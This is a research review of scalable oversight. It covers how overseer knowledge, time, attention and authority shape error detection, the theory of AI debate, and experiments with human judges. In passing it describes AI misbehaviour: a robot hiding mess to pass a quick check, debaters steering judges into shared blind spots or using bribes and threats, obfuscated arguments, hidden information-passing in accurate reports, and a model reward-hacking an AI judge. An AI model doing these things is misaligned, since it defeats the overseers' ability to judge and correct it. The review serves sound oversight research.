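# Expert evaluator or busy operator: whose competence should scalable oversight assume?

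## What an overseer needs: knowledge, time and attention

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for methods to let people judge AI output they lack the ability or resources to judge well unaided. Such methods are needed because developing AI systems depends on people to choose training data, say which of two answers they prefer, look for faults before release and monitor the system in use. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgment enters at all these stages, and that researchers have barely examined its cognitive and social properties.

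*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, used the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would learn from the verdict of a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the office. No user has time to do that for every training example, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and it can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and letting the system learn when the quick ones are reliable. The user in this example knows perfectly well how to judge whether an office is clean but lacks the time to inspect it carefully for every training example.

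An overseer is any person whose judgment should catch or correct bad AI output. That person may be an expert evaluator, who has the relevant skill, enough time and full attention, or a busy operator, who checks AI output as one duty among many, at a pace that someone else sets. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines "expert evaluators" as people who have all the skills or knowledge a task needs and who make a good-faith effort. The definition leaves out how much other work those people have. A method that works for expert evaluators may fail for busy operators, so it matters which of them its designers had in mind.

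### Oversight in training and oversight in use

During training, raters score or compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During use, a person's judgment stops or corrects a single output, such as when a doctor rejects a suggested diagnosis or a programmer refuses a change to the code.

During training, one careless rating among many thousands hardly changes a model, but a mistake that most raters share trains the model to repeat it. This is why AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda concentrates on systematic error in the training signal. Once the model is in use, one careless approval may be enough to hurt someone. Delay also matters more then, because an agent that needs permission has to wait for an answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that a learning system may take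 too many risky actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge.

The two settings also affect each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that if developers train a system on the approval of tired or inattentive people, training will reward whatever keeps them approving, including the conditions that made them poor overseers. This is an inference from research on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and no experiment has yet observed the whole feedback loop. The paper proposes checking approval against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing.

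### The parts of competence

An overseer needs knowledge, meaning enough skill and information to tell a good output from a bad one. They also need time, measured in minutes per item, and attention, meaning focus on the item during those minutes. Finally, they need the authority to say no and have that decision take effect.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority corresponds to causal power, and attention falls under self-control. They argue that time pressure weakens these conditions. A person with seconds to react to a warning cannot understand the situation and, in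 the extreme case, cannot act before it is too late. Fitting intentions have little to do with competence, since a bigot who oversees a university admissions system may be skilled, alert and unhurried, and use those advantages to do harm.

A person can have knowledge, time or attention without the other two. Bowman and colleagues' experiment happens to separate knowledge from time. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects without a time limit. By the researchers' account they made a serious effort, but they did not know the material and got 57% right on their own. The other task allowed five minutes for questions about a short story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any educated English speaker can answer such questions after reading the story, and untimed teams in earlier work reached 94%. Under the limit, individuals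 got 49%, and pooling their votes raised this only to 50%. Each task's results come from only four people. The researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each group for doing too well, and the one dropped from the reading task, apparently a gifted speed-reader, had scored 89%.

Overseers can lose attention even when they have the knowledge and time they need. During the Second World War, airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a volume from the US National Academies, they had extensive training and strong reasons to care, but still missed more signals the longer they watched. Sterz and colleagues imagine a similar problem for a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

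A lack of authority is less visible. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. In milder and fairly common cases, an overseer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a bad output pass. Losing the power to choose may also weaken the overseer's grasp of the situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responses to a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Because these findings are based on how people felt, the study offers little evidence about whether they would have caught fewer errors.

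Overseers can also lose knowledge they already have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that people who rely on AI systems get less practice and less feedback, and so lose some of the expertise they need to oversee those systems.

### Outputs nobody can understand, and outputs nobody can afford to check

A competent, honest person may fail to judge an output because no amount of study would be enough, or because there is too much to study. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, derives the whole problem of scalable oversight from these two difficulties, the complexity of what AI systems do and the cost of having people evaluate it often.

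When an AI agent fixes a bug and submits its code for review, a good programmer with a day to spend could read the change, the tests and the log of what the agent did, and say with some confidence whether the change opens a security hole. With only ten minutes, the same programmer would be partly guessing. In the extreme case, lack of time amounts to lack of understanding, since an output that would take a project's entire budget to check is, for practical purposes, beyond understanding. In practice, no output gets the entire budget. Somebody decides, openly or by default, how much labour to spend on each one, and that amount determines which faults a reviewer can find. Many of the faults that escape oversight may therefore be ones that reviewers could understand if they had more time. The share of such faults depends on the task and changes as systems become more capable.

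A method must supply knowledge if the overseer doesn't understand the subject, but if the obstacle is time, it must reduce the minutes needed for each sound judgment, which experts need just as badly. Some methods aim to do both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes long legal contracts. If a second copy of the system points to suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they are flawed. This saves a lawyer from reading the whole contract, and it may show a layperson a flaw they would not have found by reading it.

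An overseer's lack of knowledge is easy to confuse, from outside, with a lack of time or attention. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem, and observes that these limits can make people miss part of the information even when all of it is in front of them. Voudouris and colleagues separate the causes into five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and expertise-limited verification. But grouping attention with throughput hides a difference, because more minutes per item fix a shortage of time, while longer periods of monitoring can make attention worse.

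### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

To measure this, researchers use terms from signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as picking a faint signal out of noise. A miss is a bad output that the overseer lets through, and the hit rate is the share of bad outputs the overseer catches. A false alarm is a good output that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs the overseer rejects.

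These rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell bad from good, and their decision threshold, which is how much suspicion it takes before they say no. Raising the threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, while better sensitivity can raise hits and lower false alarms. In the standard model, sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

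### Machine advice, long watches and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a founding experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they monitored gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without one. On another six events, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

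The experimenters had told these students that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The students even underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in it cannot explain why they did not check the gauges. Still, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published version, leads with the better performance of the unaided group, which the report's figures support for the events where the aid failed but not for the session as a whole.

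People also detect less the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s to find the best shift length for radar operators. As Shalev describes the experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported the rare double steps, which occurred 12 times every 20 minutes. Detection fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low. A half-hour break restored it, but warning participants to be on high alert during a supposed danger period had no effect.

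Researchers still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, traces the disagreement to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers adopt a stricter threshold, J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, and Jerison and Pickett suggested that watchers sometimes stop looking. The review also acknowledges that much of the laboratory work has an air of unreality, so planners should not set shift lengths directly from the half-hour figure.

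In laboratory search tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also holds for specialists at their real work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary caseload of 14 breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The researchers acknowledge that clinic and laboratory differ in more than rarity, but one would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where they believe the patients are real.

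The effect may be even stronger for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for illegal objects. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Haste explains some of this effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that searchers respond faster when targets are rare and that their misses are easy to reduce, so letting overseers take back an answer is a simple safeguard.

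### A day of 200 items

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI outputs in an eight-hour day, which allows 144 seconds each with no breaks. Two of the outputs (1%) are wrong. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer catches an average of 1.6 of the two errors a day and rejects about ten of the 198 good outputs, so roughly one flag in seven is right. Someone who approved everything would judge 198 outputs correctly, compared with about 190 for this reviewer, so accuracy is a useless measure here. If each flag needs ten minutes of follow-up, the flags take nearly two hours, leaving about 110 seconds to review each output.

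If the hit rate halves to 40%, the reviewer catches 0.8 errors a day and misses 1.2, three times as many as before. The effect on flags depends on why the hit rate fell, and the possible explanations are the ones from the vigilance dispute.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 2 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1 in 7 |
| Less able to tell bad from good, same false-alarm rate | 0.8 | 9.9 | 1 in 13 |
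| Passes half the items without looking | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1 in 7 |
| As able as before (d′ of about 2.5), stricter threshold | 0.8 | 0.6 | more than 1 in 2 |

A manager who sees only the flags would think the reviewer in the last row was the best of the four, and would notice nothing wrong with the one who has stopped looking at half the work. Misses stay hidden until they do harm, unless someone plants known errors in the work. Evans and colleagues suggest using their planted mammograms as a routine audit.

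## The judge assumed in the theory of debate

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and that the dispute narrows until a person can settle what remains.

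Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how debate might work for a large change to a program. One debater writes the change, and the other reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to find out which version the system runs, without understanding the whole change. Someone who works with that system every day could do this in a minute, while someone new to it might need an hour.

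### The human as an oracle

The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed a judge who can solve only problems in P, those a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They proved that two all-powerful debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way but its time is not. One example is working out which player can force a win in a board game of limited length. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of oversight should put learning at its centre, while acknowledging the temptation to conclude from this proof that people could supervise models that powerful.

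Later versions represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. A set of instructions in ordinary language serves as the computer program. Whenever the instructions call for a human opinion on a question, the oracle returns 0 or 1. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgment as a black box of this kind.

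The theory treats every answer from an oracle as taking the same effort, whether a person would need two seconds or an afternoon to give it. It has no term for fatigue, hurry or workload, so the quality of an answer does not depend on how many questions came before. In most of this research the answers are also right by definition because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. The theory therefore assumes the judge has enough knowledge, time and attention for every small question. It also gives the judge authority, because the verdict determines the debaters' reward.

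One version of the theory, doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), allows for noise by letting the oracle answer the same question differently on different occasions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates its rules. Answers are independent, even when a question is repeated, and the judge settles a dispute by drawing 192d² log 100 samples. Here d is 150 times K, and K measures how far the final result can move when the oracle's probabilities shift slightly. With K = 1, a dispute over one human judgment would take more than 19 million answers. Nobody proposes collecting that many from people, since the constants are there to make a proof work. The independence assumption is harder to justify, because a person who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again when it is repeated.

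As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* listed judges who depart from the ideal among the obstacles to realistic debates, and left open how well debate holds up with such judges. It also warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or win with a bribe or threat that need not be real as long as the judge believes it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from AISI, outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Its summary lists "good human input" as one of the ingredients, and the argument covers only uses that can tolerate some errors.

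### Counting the judge's queries

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use debate query complexity to measure how much a judge has to read. Suppose a function f answers yes (1) or no (0) for each n-bit input x. One debater argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing messages. The judge then reads single bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for an honest debater to always be able to secure the right verdict, whatever the opponent does. The debate can be any length, since only the judge's reading counts.

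The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit computes f. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one, for instance by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice, who argues that f outputs 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob, who argues that f outputs 1, either accepts her work or names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, looks up what Alice wrote for the gate and its two inputs, and checks these three bits against the gate's rule. If they break the rule, Bob wins. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, because that contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

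If the true answer is 1, Alice cannot write out a faultless computation that ends in 0, so Bob always has a gate to name. If the true answer is 0, an honest Alice makes no mistake and Bob has nothing to point to. Picking out one gate takes log₂(circuit size) bits and the check takes three more, which gives the bound

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3.

In a computation with a million gates, a gate's location takes about 20 bits to specify, so the judge makes about 23 queries. Doubling the size of the computation adds one query.

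Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning if the judge is an efficient algorithm. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, Bob names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that every problem efficient debates can decide can be decided with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. Any function that depends on all n bits needs at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge pick queries at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers that minimum by at most three.

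The number of queries does not translate directly into human work. About 20 of the 23 queries only spell out a location, which a screen could highlight for the judge, and the other three make up one very simple check. Which version of a library a system runs is also a single narrow question, but the judge may need ten minutes to find and read the log containing the answer. Alice also could not write out a person's reasoning gate by gate. The paper's open problems include judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

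### When the judge misreads

The judge in these theorems never makes a mistake. The following figures are this report's own illustration of the effect of mistakes and do not come from the paper. If the judge independently misreads each query 1% of the time, all 23 readings are right with probability 0.99²³, or about 79%. At a 5% error rate, that probability falls to about 31%. If the judge reads each bit three times and goes with the majority, the 5% error rate drops to about 0.7% per bit and the chance of getting all 23 right rises to about 85%, but this takes 69 readings.

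Misreadings protect a dishonest Alice more than they hurt an honest one. When Alice is honest, a judge who misreads the location checks another gate that is also correct. Only errors in the check's three readings can then hurt her, so a true claim survives at least 97% of the time at the 1% error rate and 86% at the 5% rate. But if Alice has cheated at a single gate, a judge who goes to the wrong one finds no error and lets her false claim win.

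If the judge misreads a bit the same way all three times, repetition does not help and the figure stays at 31%. Suppose instead that the judge always gets 4% of queries wrong and gets each of the others wrong at random 1% of the time. A single reading of each query still gives about 31%, but a majority of three raises this to only about 39%.

The reviewer with 200 outputs a day had 144 seconds for each, which allows six seconds per query, or two seconds per reading if each query must be read three times. Asking few queries therefore saves time only if the judge answers each one carefully, and real judges do not always do so. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) traced 25% of the wrong verdicts in its debates partly to inattention.

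Zhang and colleagues include such lapses in their theory, but it covers a person questioning a single model, as in consultancy, rather than a debate. The person picks one small check at a time, and each passed check adds evidence. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or if the rounds run out before the evidence reaches a fixed threshold. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule with J requirements can check one at random and has at least a 1-in-J chance of exposing a conflict if there is one. Effort, expertise and the check's mental load affect how reliably the person carries it out, and fatigue limits the number of rounds.

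Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail and leave less effort for each check. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim that must pass ten checks is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of acceptance, even if the model answers every question adequately. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, on matrix multiplication, five small checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while a single large check with the same total effort does not. This result depends on mental loads they assumed, and their simulations used language models in place of people. They also cite a 2020 warning from Saunders and colleagues, who showed each judge a single step of an argument and found that the combined verdict was unreliable.

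### Debaters who cannot find the flaw

The figure of 23 queries also depends on Bob always being able to find the faulty gate. A dishonest debater may break an easy question into hard pieces, so that the honest debater knows there is an error somewhere but cannot locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and AISI notes that it came up in OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters.

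Prover-estimator debate is designed to limit the problem. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then say which probability is wrong, and in which direction. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. The tradeoff is that Alice can count on winning with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement natural because human judgments are fuzzy, and an argument that needs many imprecise judgments to fit together exactly deserves suspicion. They corrected an error in their definition of stability in the 2026 version of the paper.

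In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be bad, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper is enough to reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if her argument is this delicate.

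This protocol can require many more human answers than cross-examination. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level of a five-level argument, a single run may have only a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. The debate would then have to run about a thousand times for a better-than-even chance of catching it, with a person answering a question at the end of each run. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

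The guarantee for true claims also relies on the human judge agreeing with a truthful Alice every time. A judge who errs on 1% of the final questions would reject a true claim in about ten of the thousand runs, while a false claim would fail in perhaps one. Asking several people each question would help only to the extent that their errors are independent.

### A human who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

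Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a large computation that consults people at many points. With unlimited resources, one could follow every branch of the computation instead of letting the debaters choose where to look. If people are systematically biased, even the full computation may give unsafe answers, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same ones.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured under some distribution μ, and that no one knows which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly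 when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set. An argument that rests on one human answer will generally fail, because Bob can replace that answer.

Bob cannot list his rejections for every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him, named Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff decides which answers to reject, and the protocol resets him after every question to keep his decisions consistent. A random sample of questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many answers. The scheme's weakness is that Cliff must have worked out a great deal before the debate begins.

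It also matters which questions μ describes. They could be the questions people ordinarily meet, or those that reach the human at the end of a debate between trained debaters. A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions may be wrong on most of the questions that reach them in a debate, if the debaters learn to produce strange ones that fall mostly within the other 1%. Researchers can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, but the share that people get wrong remains an assumption.

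Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that no experiment could verify ε, because for many of the questions we would want to ask a human, there are no true answers to compare with the human's. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's rejections. The questions relevant to any one problem may be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could reject every relevant answer and stay within his limit.

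On measuring ε, Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. If researchers also know μ, which he called hard, they can learn something about ε by comparison. This uses expert evaluators' answers to estimate busy operators' error rate. It can reveal mistakes caused by haste or missing knowledge, but not mistakes the careful team also makes. Irving also suggested raising ε until the method stops making progress on the task, then lowering it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the task can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make.

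A single ε also leaves out when and why people err. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wrote that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to push their errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured on rested volunteers would be a poor guide to how often the same people err near the end of a shift.

### Blind spots that judges share

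A debater whose reward depends on the verdict has a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketched an analysis in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. There is some evidence that judges can be steered this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judging detective cases shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used rhetoric aimed at a known bias. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained against an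 AI judge learned tricks such as remarking that the judge was convinced.

Steering does not require false statements. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can keep its reports accurate enough to win while choosing them to convey information about an unrelated matter. Even if each round conveys very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist across rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

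Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy for systematic errors. The Condorcet jury theorem lends support to the idea. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, decide independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. Under these conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. If nine independent jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

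The condition most at risk from debaters who seek out blind spots is that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If they steer the dispute to a question on which a common bias leaves each juror only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine jurors is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Voudouris likewise warns that aggregation can amplify a bias that jurors share. Adding jurors also helps little when they err on the same cases. *SLMJury* (2026) found this with AI judges, where the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

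Juries also take time. Nine jurors who take two minutes each use 18 minutes of labour per verdict, and an employer with a fixed budget could give those minutes to one careful judge instead. AISI's agenda includes the questions of whether pooling several raters' answers improves training, and whether giving each rater more time to reflect helps or hurts, since slower ratings mean fewer of them. The better use of the 18 minutes depends on why people make mistakes. More time can help a judge who was rushed, and more jurors can cancel out random errors, but neither is likely to correct a mistaken belief that all of them hold.

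## The people who judged in debate and question-answering experiments

Experiments with human judges can test how much time, knowledge and company a judge needs. Most of those on scalable oversight use a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. A non-expert works with an AI system that knows more than they do but may mislead them, and experts supply the correct answers for marking. The design is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between that of the non-expert and that of the experts. If the non-expert's answers come close to the experts', the oversight method has made up for the non-expert's missing knowledge. These experiments don't test the effects of limited time or attention, and researchers usually make sure that judges have enough of both.

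### Practised debaters with no clock

Debate with human judges had an early success at New York University. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, all employees of the university at the time, to serve as both debaters and judges. In the main comparison, the debaters were therefore people standing in for AI systems. Twelve of the 19 were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

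Each session was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw a question with two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and the short passages they quoted. Judges could question the debaters, spend as long as they liked on the arguments, and decide when to stop. Afterwards they learned the right answer, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

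Judges gave the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges often recognized them as wrong without an opponent's help.

The researchers did put a price on the judge's time. Each judge's score for a session was

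score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. For a judge who was 90% sure, another round was worth the penalty if it promised to make them 92% sure. On this measure the average judge scored −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Tossing a coin at the start and stopping there would have scored −1, so consultancy was not worth the judge's trouble.

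Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and the score decided only their place on a leaderboard. They had no financial reason to hurry, but some still stopped too soon. In 25% of the mistaken debates the judge ended the session after a single round, and in another 8% immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. Together that is a third of the mistakes, though only about eight debates. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. Michael and colleagues suggest that the effort of judging another round may have discouraged judges from continuing, which the researchers had not allowed for. An operator with a queue waiting will probably cut debates short more often than these practised debaters on hourly pay, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more often. The researchers propose, among other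 remedies, requiring another round after the first and after any change of mind, which would take more of the operator's time.

### Crowdworkers who read one debate each

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, and debate again helped human judges who could not read the source text. The latest experiments have no hidden text and use crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific.

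In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. A judge chose which of two statements was true, read a three-round debate, and chose again. To hold the judges' attention, the researchers limited each debater to 100 words a turn, so no debate ran much over 600 words. Judges had to be native English speakers and promise not to look anything up.

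The paper's 507 human decisions come from five experiments, and the main result for debate rests on 92 of them. In that group, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, so the debate did more than make people change answers at random. The judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

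Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser (consultancy), accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate and consultancy groups finished about nine percentage points apart in accuracy, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people. The change within the debate group is therefore better evidence for debate than the comparison with consultancy.

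The experiment also offers evidence on whether extra time is better used for more jurors or more discussion. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had already read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the voters' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, so weighting improved the final result by only two groups. Across the experiments that supplied these voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. Under the jury theorem, three independent jurors with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, very close to the 62.5% from the unweighted vote.

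In a separate experiment, people who had read a debate discussed it for three to ten minutes, which did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). On this evidence, three people voting without a meeting would do no worse than the same three people in a meeting, and would take less time.

Confidence may also help an employer decide which verdicts to act on. In the pooled debate data, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge was at least 85% confident. But judges were that confident in only 27.6% of verdicts, and somebody would have to review the rest.

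A developer who cannot get enough human attention might use AI judges instead. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

Crowdworkers were also the judges in the study by Liu and colleagues, which found that manipulative styles shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). After a practice round with feedback, each person read one debate of six turns about a detective story they had not seen. One side might overload its case with jargon, pad it with extra words, use faulty logic, or keep returning to an early piece of information. The study paid participants $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes and another $0.50 for naming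 the real culprit. Each of the four styles shifted judgments in the same direction, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself.

The researchers first tested the debates on six AI judges and kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of them and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for debates selected because they swayed AI judges, and ordinary debates might sway people less. On the other hand, no model had trained against these judges or adapted its style to an individual, as a real debater might.

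Only 30% of participants could say which side was using the style, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Prompting people to check the physical evidence might help, but those who look for it unprompted may simply be better judges. Accuracy was 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and some of the gap may come from differences in their difficulty.

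### People who knew the AI's answer

In Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would do no better than chance. People who oversee a real system usually see its answer first and have good reason to think it is right. Open consultancy experiments match this situation by having the AI system argue for whichever answer it chooses. The useful comparison is then between a person using an oversight method and one who simply accepts the system's answer.

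In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments of this kind. They first re-examined the sandwiching experiment of Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could question an AI assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. Bowman and colleagues had credited this partly to skilled questioning. In the data on specialised exam questions, however, participants whose final answers were right had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, while those whose final answers were wrong had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

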